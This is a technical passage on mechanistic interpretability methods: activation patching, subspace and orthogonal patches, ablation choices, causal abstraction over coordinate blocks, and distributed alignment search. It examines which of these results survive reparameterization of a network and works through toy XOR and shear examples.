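Just as one function may allow several mechanisms, one network's intervention results may allow several algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They began with circuits, which are subnetworks that reproduce the behaviour on their own. They ran every possible subnetwork with everything else deleted and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. This procedure tests only whether the circuit gets the right outputs and whether the assigned gates fit its activations, without patching anything.

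The causal test starts from an algorithm instead. The researchers took a formula, such as "$a$ OR $b$, but not both", and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate values with an IIA of exactly 1. Both formulas they tried on the example network passed, with a total of 159 minimal mappings from the formulas' values to neurons and ranges of activation.

In another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas that they could build from AND, OR and NOT within three levels. Interventions ruled out 52 of them. The other four passed, with 12 successful mappings in total. All 12 mappings assign $a$ AND $b$, or its negation, to the same neuron in the first hidden layer, and assign $a$ OR $b$, or its negation, to one or both of that layer's other neurons. The four formulas are variants of the tally network's method that differ mainly in their negations and repeated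 steps.

In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, trained on a single logic gate, an average of 2.7 algorithms passed the causal test, with about ten mappings in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and that of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

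It is hard to say how much of this carries over to large models. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were only three neurons wide and the test was again the weaker, circuit-based one. Perfect IIA for the same algorithm in two networks does not show that they work alike, since each may also have perfect IIA for other algorithms that were not tested.

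### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

One way around this problem is to compare two networks without first deciding which algorithm either one uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an interpretation as an algorithm described at a fixed level of detail. Its implementations are all the circuits that it causally abstracts under an allowed class of alignment maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of each lies within a small distance of some implementation of the other.

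The level of detail has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise one could describe any network as a single step from input to output, and Sun and Toneva prove that all networks with the same outputs would then count as equivalent. They also prove that two detailed circuits with the same outputs have a bijective translation between them if each has a variable that doesn't affect its output, so the allowed translations need a limit too.

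Nobody can list every implementation, so their test, called congruity, samples some. It makes variants of a model by altering components that do not matter for the task, such as attention heads outside the relevant circuit. It then checks whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second model, and repeats the check with the roles reversed. If $s$ counts how often a model's own variant was at least as close over $n$ rounds, the score is

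$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

A score near 1 means the second model is as hard to tell from the first as the first model's own variants are. A score of 0 usually means the variants were always closer to the first model than the second model was.

They calibrated the test on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. Since the transformers for each algorithm varied widely in depth and width, the scores reflected more than architecture.

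The second experiment used GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier circuit studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this task and the Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in a family also share training data and design choices, and either could make their activations similar. Two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with one GPT-2 model each, which the researchers could not fully explain.

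Interventions create the variants, but the final comparison is a geometric distance based on how well a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. The formal definition allows only maps that never lengthen a vector. Rotating a layer leaves this distance unchanged, but stretching one coordinate can change it, so congruity is not invariant under every reparameterization. Its success on the list task is some evidence that a measurement can reveal mechanism without that invariance.

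### Is the dependence a defect?

Claims about how a network computes something must be able to differ between networks that compute the same thing. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance suits attribution, but applying it to mechanisms would prevent us from saying that the copy network stores $a$ and the tally network doesn't, which is true and easy to check.

Invariantists therefore can't reject cosine similarity just because it can differ between two networks with the same outputs, unless they also reject most results from patching part of a layer. The case for patching covers only networks related by an invertible map. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) proposes two requirements that fit this narrower position. A property of a computation should not vary when someone redescribes the same dynamics, and it should show up when an intervention changes those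 dynamics. By the second requirement, a lookup table that reproduces another system's outputs can still count as a different computation.

The dependence becomes a problem when someone presents a result about one network as a result about the task. Three heads may be necessary for GPT-2 small to identify the indirect object, but the reseeded models show that the task does not always require three. Yao and colleagues asked that a network's geometry be stable across training runs before anyone generalises from it, and it is fair to ask the same of patching results.

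In the XOR example, the difference in mechanism matters in practice even though the outputs are the same. Suppose we freeze both encoders and train new decoders to output $a$ alone. The copy network can learn this at once, but the tally network can't, because its encoder maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same state and they need different answers. The patching experiment had already revealed that shared state, so we could have predicted the failure. For trained models, it would be useful to test whether pairs that respond alike to patches also stay alike on new inputs, or after the same further training, more often than pairs that match only in their outputs.

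*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test by comparing two networks of the same architecture that draw almost the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors to a website bred one network over many generations by choosing images they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent to copy its output. When the researchers varied single weights, the bred network's skull changed in orderly ways, such as opening its mouth wider or winking, while the trained network's skull became meaninglessly distorted.

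These interventions changed weights instead of patching activations, and the researchers chose which ones to display, although they released the full set. Moving along random directions in weight space gave the same contrast, which counts against the possibility that they were viewing the trained network in the wrong basis. The two skull networks therefore show that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly in how well they tolerate small changes. Kumar and colleagues expect the disorganised network to be worse at learning and generalising too, but they support this mainly with argument and analogy.

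## Which transformations preserve a subspace intervention

A patch keeps its result when it is transported to new coordinates, but researchers usually describe one only by naming a direction or subspace and saying that they replaced the activation along it. That description is enough to repeat the experiment in some coordinate systems but not in others.

### A patch needs two subspaces

A projection is a matrix $P$ for which applying it twice is the same as applying it once, $P^2 = P$. It splits an activation vector $h$ into $Ph$ and the remainder $h - Ph$. A subspace patch takes the first part from the source and keeps the second part from the base:

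$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The patch replaces the content in the subspace that the projection maps onto and keeps the content in the subspace that the projection sends to zero. These two subspaces make up the splitting, and the first does not determine the second. In a plane, if the replaced subspace is the horizontal axis, the kept subspace can be any other line through the origin. *NObSP* (2026), which uses such projections to interpret networks, describes the general, "oblique" case as moving parallel to one subspace until you reach the other. An orthogonal projection is the special case in which the two subspaces are perpendicular.

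Most definitions of subspace patching use the special case. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch along a unit vector $v$ as

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v,$$

which leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the same rule for subspaces of any dimension. The definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* is wider. It applies an invertible function to the activations, swaps perpendicular subspaces of the result, and undoes the function. If the function is an arbitrary invertible matrix, this can produce any splitting. But DAS itself searches only over rotations, which keep perpendicular subspaces perpendicular.

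The paper's small example of an orthogonal patch is another AND network with a layer rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs True if its two hidden units sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output to True. Patching the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays False. Patching along (0.94, 0.34), the direction in which the first input moves the hidden state, gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is True.

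Now change coordinates with an invertible matrix $A$, so that $h' = Ah$. The transported patch undoes $A$, patches as before and reapplies $A$:

$$A\big(h_{\text{base}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big) = h'_{\text{base}} + APA^{-1}(h'_{\text{source}} - h'_{\text{base}}).$$

The matrix $APA^{-1}$ is also a projection. $A$ maps the subspace that $P$ replaces to the one that $APA^{-1}$ replaces, and the subspace that $P$ keeps to the one that $APA^{-1}$ keeps. Adding a constant shift to the new coordinates does not change this projection, because the shift cancels in the difference between source and base. Writing the patch in the new coordinates therefore requires knowing where $A$ sends both subspaces.

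The kept subspace explains why patching the toy network's first unit gave 3 before the shear but 5 after it. The base was (0, 1) and the source (2, 3). Under the shear $(h_1 + h_2,\ h_2)$, the relevant matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad APA^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The base becomes (1, 1) and the source (5, 3), so they differ by (4, 2). The transported projection maps this difference to (2, 0). Adding that to the base gives the patched state (3, 1), which produces the correct output, 3.

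The shear sends the patched direction, (1, 0), to itself, so a researcher who knows only the direction would run an orthogonal patch along (1, 0) in the new network. That patch adds (4, 0) to the base, giving (5, 1) and an output of 5. It changes the same direction as the original patch but keeps a different subspace. The original patch kept the content along (0, 1), which the shear sends to (1, 1), while the orthogonal patch keeps the content along (0, 1) in the new coordinates.

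Both patches move the base along the same line, but the kept subspace determines how far. If a patch in the original network keeps the content along $(c, 1)$ for some number $c$, the amount of $(1, 0)$ in a state is $h_1 - c\,h_2$, which is $-c$ for the base and $2 - 3c$ for the source. The patch adds the difference, $2 - 2c$, to the first unit, so the output is $3 - 2c$. This is 3 when $c = 0$, 5 when $c = -1$, and 1 when $c = 1$, which is also the output without a patch. Since $c$ can be any number, "patching the direction $(1, 0)$" can give any output unless the kept subspace is also specified.

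For a single direction $v$, one can also write the projection as $P = v w^\top$ with $w^\top v = 1$. The vector $w$ measures how much of $v$ a state contains, and the patch writes the new amount along $v$. A change of coordinates sends $v$ to $Av$ but $w$ to $A^{-\top}w$, just as keys and queries in an attention head transform by inverse transposes of each other. An orthogonal patch uses the same vector to measure and to write, which works only in coordinate systems where $v$ and $w$ point the same way.

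### When an orthogonal patch survives

Suppose an orthogonal patch replaces a subspace $U$ and keeps its orthogonal complement $U^\perp$. After the change of coordinates, the transported patch replaces $AU$ and keeps $AU^\perp$. This is an orthogonal patch if and only if these two subspaces are still perpendicular, that is, if

$$(Au)^\top (Aw) = u^\top A^\top A\, w = 0 \quad \text{for every } u \in U \text{ and } w \in U^\perp.$$

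In an orthonormal basis that lists $U$ first and $U^\perp$ second, $A^\top A$ must be block-diagonal, with zeros wherever a row from one subspace meets a column from the other. For the shear,

$$A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the 1s off the diagonal are why the patch along (1, 0) went wrong. But the shear does keep one pair of perpendicular directions perpendicular, roughly (1, 1.62) and (1, −0.62), and orthogonal patches along either of them survive. Every invertible matrix has such directions, namely the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$. A researcher who checks one subspace and finds no change has therefore learned little about the others.

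To preserve orthogonal patches for every $U$, the matrix has to be much more restricted. Take any two perpendicular unit vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$. The condition for the first of them makes the off-diagonal entry $(A^\top A)_{ij}$ zero. Since $e_i + e_j$ and $e_i - e_j$ are perpendicular too, the condition also gives

$$(e_i + e_j)^\top A^\top A\,(e_i - e_j) = (A^\top A)_{ii} - (A^\top A)_{jj} = 0,$$

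so all the diagonal entries are equal. Hence $A^\top A$ is a positive multiple of the identity, and $A$ is a rotation or reflection times a single scale factor.

The invertible linear maps that preserve orthogonal patching along every direction are exactly those that preserve cosine similarity. Some people reject cosine similarity because a general linear map can change it, but the same objection applies to reporting the effect of patching "along $v$", since an orthogonal patch described by its direction alone also depends on right angles. If the experimenter specifies both the subspace being patched and the subspace being kept, the full claim holds under every invertible linear map. The experimenter then has to explain why the patch should keep that subspace and not another.

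How much this matters depends on where in a transformer the patch takes place. The residual stream's known weight symmetry is a rotation, which preserves orthogonal patches. Inside an attention head, the weights can absorb any invertible matrix applied to the values, and such a matrix does not necessarily preserve an orthogonal patch on part of a value vector.

A ReLU layer falls in between. Its weights can absorb a positive rescaling of each unit, which makes $A^\top A$ diagonal but with unequal entries. This rescaling preserves patches on single neurons or sets of neurons, but generally not patches along rotated directions. In the toy network, with base (0, 1), source (2, 5) and direction (1, 1), the orthogonal patch gives (3, 4) and an output of 7. If the first unit is multiplied by 3 and the decoder divides it by 3, the base is still (0, 1), but the source becomes (6, 5) and the direction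 becomes (3, 1). The orthogonal patch then gives (6.6, 3.2), and the output is $6.6/3 + 3.2 = 5.4$. Training could have arrived at either scale without changing the network's unpatched outputs, so the difference between 7 and 5.4 is due to an arbitrary scale.

One can also choose the kept subspace without using right angles, for instance by requiring that the replaced and kept parts be uncorrelated over a fixed set of inputs. If the activations vary in every direction, exactly one kept subspace meets this requirement. Uncorrelated parts stay uncorrelated after any invertible linear map, so researchers who start from the same direction and inputs will run the same patch in any linear coordinates. However, the patch changes with the inputs, and the network may not treat uncorrelated parts separately.

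### When the output hides the difference

Two different patches can still produce the same output. In the toy network, patching along (1, −1) with the original base (0, 1) and source (2, 3) changes nothing, because their difference, (2, 2), has no component along that direction. The output is 1. When the first unit is multiplied by 3 as before, the orthogonal patch along the new direction, (3, −1), moves the base from (0, 1) to (4.8, −0.6). The output is $4.8/3 - 0.6$, which is again 1, because the decoder adds the two original activations and their changes, +1.6 and −1.6, cancel. A decoder that read only the first original unit would have returned 0 for the first patch and 1.6 for the second.

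Large networks have many directions along which activations can change without affecting the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues point out that the hidden activations of a feed-forward block affect the rest of the model only through the matrix that follows them. If that matrix maps a direction to zero, patching along that direction alone doesn't change the block's output, however far the patch moves the activations.

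Coarse scoring can also hide a difference. If the toy network classified any output above 2 as "yes", the original patch and the orthogonal patch under the shear would both produce "yes", even though their outputs were 3 and 5. Equal IIA in two coordinate systems is therefore weak evidence that the experimenter ran the same patch in both. Whenever $A^\top A$ fails the block-diagonal condition, the two patches give different outputs for some combination of decoder, base and source, but that combination may not occur in the network being studied.

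### Blocks of coordinates

The results so far concern linear maps and a single patch. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider arbitrary invertible maps and require them to preserve more than the effect of one patch. They divide a layer's coordinates into blocks and match each block with one variable of an algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, each variable is computed from its own block, and setting a whole block to a fixed value has the same effect as setting the matching variable.

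Zaghw and colleagues work with blocks of coordinates because a concept often takes up several. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a long list of features with few active at once, can split one concept across several features. Newer methods that learn groups of directions typically recover visual concepts with two to four dimensions. For some kinds of model, learning provably recovers the right blocks but leaves the coordinates inside each block undetermined. Zaghw and colleagues asked whether this freedom can change what an intervention on a block means.

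The theorem characterizes the invertible maps that preserve every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks. Such a map first transforms each block separately by any invertible function, then applies a compatible permutation, which moves each coordinate only to a position with the same range of values. These maps preserve the abstractions as long as the experimenter updates the record of which coordinates belong to which block. Every other invertible map breaks at least one of the abstractions.

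The first half holds because a variable that was a function of its old block is also a function of the new block. To compute it from the new block, one can move the coordinates back, undo the change inside the block and apply the old function. Setting the old block to a fixed value also corresponds to setting the new block to a fixed value.

For the second half, Zaghw and colleagues use an algorithm in which each variable is the complete value of one block. If a map preserves this abstraction, then each old block must be computable from its new block alone, and the function that computes it must be one-to-one. Otherwise two different values of the new block would give the same old block. Two new states that differed only in that block would then come from the same old state, which is impossible if the map is invertible. So the map consists of separate invertible functions on the blocks, followed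 by the permutation.

A two-bit example shows what goes wrong outside this family. Let each bit be its own block, and let the new coordinates be $(x_1 \oplus x_2,\ x_2)$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. This is the toy network's shear, with XOR in place of addition. Setting $x_1$ to 0 in the old coordinates turns the new state $(y_1, y_2)$ into $(y_2, y_2)$, so the transported intervention copies the second coordinate into the first instead of setting the first to a fixed value. Recovering $x_1$ also requires both new coordinates, while recovering $x_2$ requires the second, so the two variables can't have separate blocks. Every transported intervention still has the right effect, by the general proof for bijective translations, but the simple statement "this coordinate stores this variable" no longer holds.

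The theorem is about preserving every abstraction, and a map outside the family may spare a particular one. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four bits in two blocks, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$, where the algorithm uses only the XOR of each block. The map

$$(x_1 \oplus x_3,\ x_2 \oplus x_3,\ x_3,\ x_4)$$

mixes the blocks, but the XOR of the first two coordinates doesn't change, because $x_3$ enters twice and cancels. The abstraction survives in the sense that each variable is still a function of its own block. The interventions fare a little worse. Setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 becomes copying $x_3$ into the first two coordinates, which is not a fixed setting. The algorithm cannot register this, since the XOR of the two copies is 0 whatever $x_3$ is. As with the decoder that adds its two units, a coarse readout conceals a change that a finer one would reveal.

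For linear maps, the theorem's condition is stricter than the one for orthogonal patches. If a matrix $A$ acts within blocks and then permutes coordinates, $A^\top A$ is block-diagonal, so $A$ preserves orthogonal patches on whole blocks. The converse is false, because rotating the plane by 45 degrees preserves every orthogonal patch but spreads each original coordinate over both new ones, so neither has its own block. Preserving orthogonal patches is enough for DAS, which can search for the rotated direction, but someone who reads variables directly off the coordinates of a sparse autoencoder needs the theorem's stricter condition.

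Interventions should target complete blocks. If training does not determine the coordinates within a block, the effect of changing one of them has no stable meaning across trained models, even if the effect of changing the whole block does.

### Moving an intervention between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues tried this on synthetic data. Each observation is a list of ten numbers generated from two pairs of hidden factors, $(s_1, u_1)$ and $(s_2, u_2)$. Each pair contributes a mixture of $s$, $u$, $s^2$, $su$ and $u^2$, and the observation is the sum of the two contributions. The algorithm has two variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and ignores $u_1$ and $u_2$.

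The experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an observation into a short code and then reconstruct it. The code had two blocks of two numbers each, and the decoder processed the blocks separately and added the results, which matches how the data were made. One autoencoder served as the reference, and ten more, trained from different random seeds, were possible recipients. Reconstruction error was measured as the squared error divided by that of always guessing the average observation, and recipients had to score at most 0.01, a threshold fixed in advance. Four of the ten qualified, with errors of about 0.008, while the other six had errors of about 0.10.

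To find which reference block held $s_1$, the researchers fitted affine maps (a matrix plus a shift) from blocks to factors, using examples with known factor values. To change $s_1$, they replaced that block with the nearest value that the fitted map sent to the new $s_1$. A second set of affine maps, fitted on the two models' codes for the same observations, carried the edited block into each recipient. The error on validation data was 0.002 to 0.006 for correctly matched blocks and near 1 for wrongly matched ones. Each recipient then decoded its edited code, and the researchers compared the result to the true observation for the new $s_1$ with the other factors unchanged.

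| Model | Reconstruction error | Error after setting $s_1$ | Error after setting $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Recipient, seed 2 | 0.0079 | 0.0119 | 0.0105 |
| Recipient, seed 3 | 0.0078 | 0.0093 | 0.0103 |
| Recipient, seed 5 | 0.0078 | 0.0106 | 0.0110 |
| Recipient, seed 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0095 | 0.0109 |

Each intervention error is an average over 5,000 cases, and all are well under the preset limit of 0.02. Moving the edit raised a recipient's error by 20% to 50% over its plain reconstruction error, so most of the error was there before any intervention.

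Many block values share the same $s_1$ and differ in $u_1$, and the rule picks the nearest one by Euclidean distance in the reference model's coordinates. If each recipient had chosen the nearest value in its own coordinates, the models could have made different edits. Choosing once and transporting the choice avoids this, but the edit still depends on the reference model's geometry. Zaghw and colleagues call the rule a convenient choice and don't claim that it is the only one.

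The experiment is also a favourable case in other ways. The decoder's structure matched the data, labelled examples identified the blocks, and selecting accurate models removed most of the candidates. The researchers transported edits only with maps of the approved kind, so the experiment tests whether such maps work in practice, not whether others fail. They say it doesn't establish an exact abstraction. The theorem assumes that someone already has the right blocks and an exact, deterministic algorithm to match them with, and finding those is most of the work for a language model.

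### Replacing a whole component

Researchers often replace a whole component, such as an attention head's output, without splitting it, but they still have to choose a replacement value. Besides a value from another input, Geiger and colleagues list zeros and averages among the common choices. Researchers call the replacement an ablation when they aim to remove the component's contribution. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add another option, the constant that keeps the network's outputs as close as possible to the originals.

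Suppose a reparameterization changes the component's value from $a$ to $T(a)$ and leaves the other components unchanged. Writing $T(c)$ into the new network then has the same effect as writing $c$ into the old one, by the same cancellation as in the proof for whole-component patches. The reparameterization therefore preserves an intervention's effect if the replacement rule produces $T(c)$ in the new coordinates whenever it produces $c$ in the old ones.

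| Replacement | Value written in | Maps of the component that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Patching or resampling | The component's value on another input | Any invertible map |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the outputs least | Any invertible map |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of inputs | Affine maps |
| Zero ablation | Zero | Maps that send zero to zero |

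Resampling passes at once, because the new network itself produces $T(c)$ on the input for which the old one produced $c$.

For optimal ablation, writing a constant $a'$ into the new network gives the same loss as writing $T^{-1}(a')$ into the old one. So if $a^*$ minimizes the loss in the old network, $T(a^*)$ minimizes it in the new one. This assumes the search finds the true minimum. Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the component's mean, and if it stops early, the endpoints in the two networks might not correspond under $T$.

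For mean ablation, the average of the new values must equal $T$ of the old average. An affine map $T(a) = Ma + b$ passes, because the average of $Ma + b$ is $M$ times the average of $a$, plus $b$. Only affine maps pass for every set of inputs. To see why, take two inputs with values $p$ and $q$, and let the second make up a share $\lambda$ of the set. The rule requires

$$T\big((1-\lambda)p + \lambda q\big) = (1-\lambda)\,T(p) + \lambda\, T(q)$$

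for any $p$, $q$ and $\lambda$, which is the definition of an affine map. Cubing a single activation is invertible but fails. If the activation is 1 on one input and 3 on another, its mean is 2, whose cube is 8, but the mean of the cubes is 14. Writing 14 into the new network is equivalent to writing about 2.41 into the old one.

Zero ablation writes zero in both networks, so it needs $T(0) = 0$. Every purely linear map satisfies this, and so does cubing, but a shift does not. If the toy network stored $h_1 + 5$ in place of $h_1$ and its decoder subtracted the 5, zeroing that unit on the base (0, 1) would give an output of −4, whereas zeroing $h_1$ in the original network gives 1. Shifts preserve mean ablation and cubing does not, so neither method is preserved by every transformation that preserves the other.

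The problem with shifts can arise in real transformers, some of which add a constant bias to every value vector in an attention head. Because the attention weights sum to one, the bias passes unchanged into the head's average. Removing it there and adding its effect to the bias that follows the output matrix therefore leaves the model's function unchanged. But zeroing the head's average deletes the bias in the original version and not in the rewritten one, so the two versions can give different measurements of how much the head matters.

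The same rules extend to part of a component if zero or the mean replaces $h_{\text{source}}$ in the projection formula. The experimenter then has to transport the splitting as well as choose a safe replacement. The splitting also matters for a whole component if the map mixes it with others, as the shear mixes the toy network's two units. In that case, even resampling "the first unit" is ambiguous.

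Surviving more transformations doesn't make a replacement a better measure of importance. Li and Janson argue that replacing a component can raise a network's loss in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also insert misleading information, as if the input had been a different one, which they call spoofing. Optimal ablation, which uses the constant with the lowest expected loss, does at least as well as any other replacement that carries no information about the current input. This is because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constant replacements, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

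"Optimal ablation for interpretability" compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, using indirect object identification. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 11% of the loss from zero ablation. So resampling seems to have added more spoofing than mean ablation, even though every invertible map of the component preserves resampling and not all of them preserve mean ablation.

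Li and Janson also used each ablation method to rank the components by importance, then compared the rankings with the one from counterfactual patching, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names. Optimal ablation agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.91, followed by mean ablation and resampling at about 0.83 and zero ablation at 0.59. Counterfactual patching is a reasonable but not neutral comparison. The matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement can keep information that a true removal would destroy.

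## What a search over rotations or linear maps can find

Researchers rarely know in advance which subspace of a layer to patch. They usually search for it by trying many alignment maps and keeping the one whose patches best match an algorithm's predictions. The IIA they report is the best score in a class of maps. How much a high score proves, and whether it would hold under a change of coordinates, depend on that class.

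### How distributed alignment search works

Before running DAS, the researcher picks an algorithm and one of its variables, a layer of the network (in a transformer, also a token position), and the number of coordinates, $k$, that will represent the variable. The search trains only an orthogonal matrix $R$, which is a rotation that may include a reflection. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and record the layer's activations, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$.
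2. Multiply both by $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Multiply the result by $R^\top$, which undoes the rotation, and run the rest of the network.
5. Make the matching replacement in the algorithm, and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the algorithm's answer a high probability.
6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the network's weights alone.

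Steps 2 to 4 amount to an orthogonal patch with the projection $P = R_k^\top R_k$, where $R_k$ contains the first $k$ rows of $R$. DAS therefore searches for the best $k$-dimensional subspace to patch orthogonally. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out pairs.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced DAS and tested it on the matching-pairs task. For a network with 16 units per layer and the algorithm that checks both pairs, the best IIA in the first layer was 0.88 with the smallest subspaces and 1.00 with the largest. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60. In the third layer, DAS scored 0.50, which is chance. These figures are for the training pairs, and the paper plots results for held-out pairs separately.

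A subspace with a perfect score may also contain other information. The same paper reports a test on BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". But a second rotation, trained inside that subspace, found a part that encoded the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. It seems that the subspace stored the two words and later layers compared them. In the matching-pairs network, the corresponding test scored about 0.51, so that subspace held the result of the comparison but not the items compared.

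### When the best score survives a change of coordinates

Let $S(\varphi)$ be the IIA of an alignment map $\varphi$ on the original network, and $S'(\varphi)$ its IIA after a reparameterization by $T$. Applying $\varphi$ to the new activations $T(h)$ runs the same patch as applying $\varphi \circ T$ to the old activations $h$, so $S'(\varphi) = S(\varphi \circ T)$. If the search covers a class of maps $V$, its best score in the new coordinates is

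$$\max_{\varphi \in V} S'(\varphi) = \max_{\varphi \in V} S(\varphi \circ T).$$

The right-hand side is a search of the original network over the maps $\varphi \circ T$. If these make up the same class $V$ for every $T$ in some group of transformations, the class is closed under composition with that group, and the best score can't change. Without closure, the two searches compare different sets of patches and nothing guarantees that they agree. (Two maps that always run the same patch count as one here.)

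The toy network shows a rotation search failing in this way. With base (0, 1) and sources (2, 3) and (2, 5), patching $h_1$ matches replacing the algorithm's variable $A$, with an output of 3 both times, so the best IIA over rotations is 1. The shear $(h_1 + h_2,\ h_2)$ turns the source-minus-base differences into (4, 2) and (6, 4), and the output is now the first coordinate. An orthogonal patch along a unit vector $(v_1, v_2)$ has to raise the output by 2 in both cases, so

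$$v_1(4v_1 + 2v_2) = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad v_1(6v_1 + 4v_2) = 2.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $v_2 = -v_1$ (since $v_1$ can't be zero), and the first then gives $v_1^2 = 1$. The vector therefore has length $\sqrt{2}$, but a rotation requires length 1, so it can satisfy either equation but not both. The best IIA has dropped to one half, although the network still computes the same function.

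| Class searched | Changes of coordinates that cannot alter the best score |
|---|---|
| Sets of stored units | Reordering units and rescaling each one |
| Rotations and reflections | Rotations and reflections, with one overall scale |
| Invertible linear maps | All invertible linear maps |
| All invertible maps | All invertible maps |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, so searching a class further down gives a score at least as high, both for the right algorithm and for every alternative. The class in the last row gives complete invariance, but under the mild assumptions of the triviality theorem, it also lets any algorithm fit any network that solves the task.

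Searching over linear maps instead of rotations doubles the number of free parameters. An orthogonal patch on a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional layer has $k(d-k)$ of them, and a linear search also chooses the kept subspace, which adds another $k(d-k)$. For one direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the number rises from 767 to 1,534. The extra parameters let the patch measure the difference between source and base along one direction and write it along another, with any amplification.

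All of this concerns the best score that any map in the class can reach, and training may not find that map. The matching-pairs figures, for instance, are the best of three runs from different random starts.

### Whitening the activations first

A researcher can get invariance under linear maps without doubling the number of parameters, by letting the data fix the scale of each direction. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the activations over a fixed set of inputs. Whitening replaces $h$ with

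$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu),$$

whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Suppose the new coordinates are $h' = Ah + b$, with $A$ invertible. Their covariance is $\Sigma' = A\Sigma A^\top$, and whitening them gives

$$z' = \Sigma'^{-1/2} A\,(h - \mu) = Qz, \qquad Q = \Sigma'^{-1/2} A\, \Sigma^{1/2}.$$

The product $QQ^\top = \Sigma'^{-1/2} A \Sigma A^\top \Sigma'^{-1/2}$ is the identity because $\Sigma' = A \Sigma A^\top$. The whitened activations in the two descriptions therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection. A search over rotations of the whitened activations is closed under these changes, so its best score is the same in all affine coordinates.

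In terms of the original activations, the whitened search tries exactly the patches whose replaced and kept parts are uncorrelated over the chosen inputs. There are as many of these as there are orthogonal patches, but most are different, and the right patch may not be among them. In the toy network, the only patch that replaces $A$ correctly for every pair swaps $h_1$ and keeps $h_2$. If the two activations are correlated, the whitened search can't try that patch in any linear coordinates, so it is equally wrong in all of them.

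Whitening also gives faint directions as much weight as strong ones. Take two uncorrelated directions with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, along which source and base differ by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. A whitened patch halfway between them changes the activation along the first direction by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\Delta_2\right).$$

In Cain's digits network, the largest standard deviation was about 49 times the smallest. After whitening, a patch could therefore turn a difference of 1 along the lowest-variance direction into a change of about 25 along the highest-variance one, whereas an orthogonal patch could add at most 0.5. Such a large change is reasonable if later layers also amplify the low-variance direction, since low variance doesn't make a direction unimportant. But if that direction is mostly noise, whitening gives the noise more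 weight. The smallest variances are also the hardest to estimate from a limited sample.

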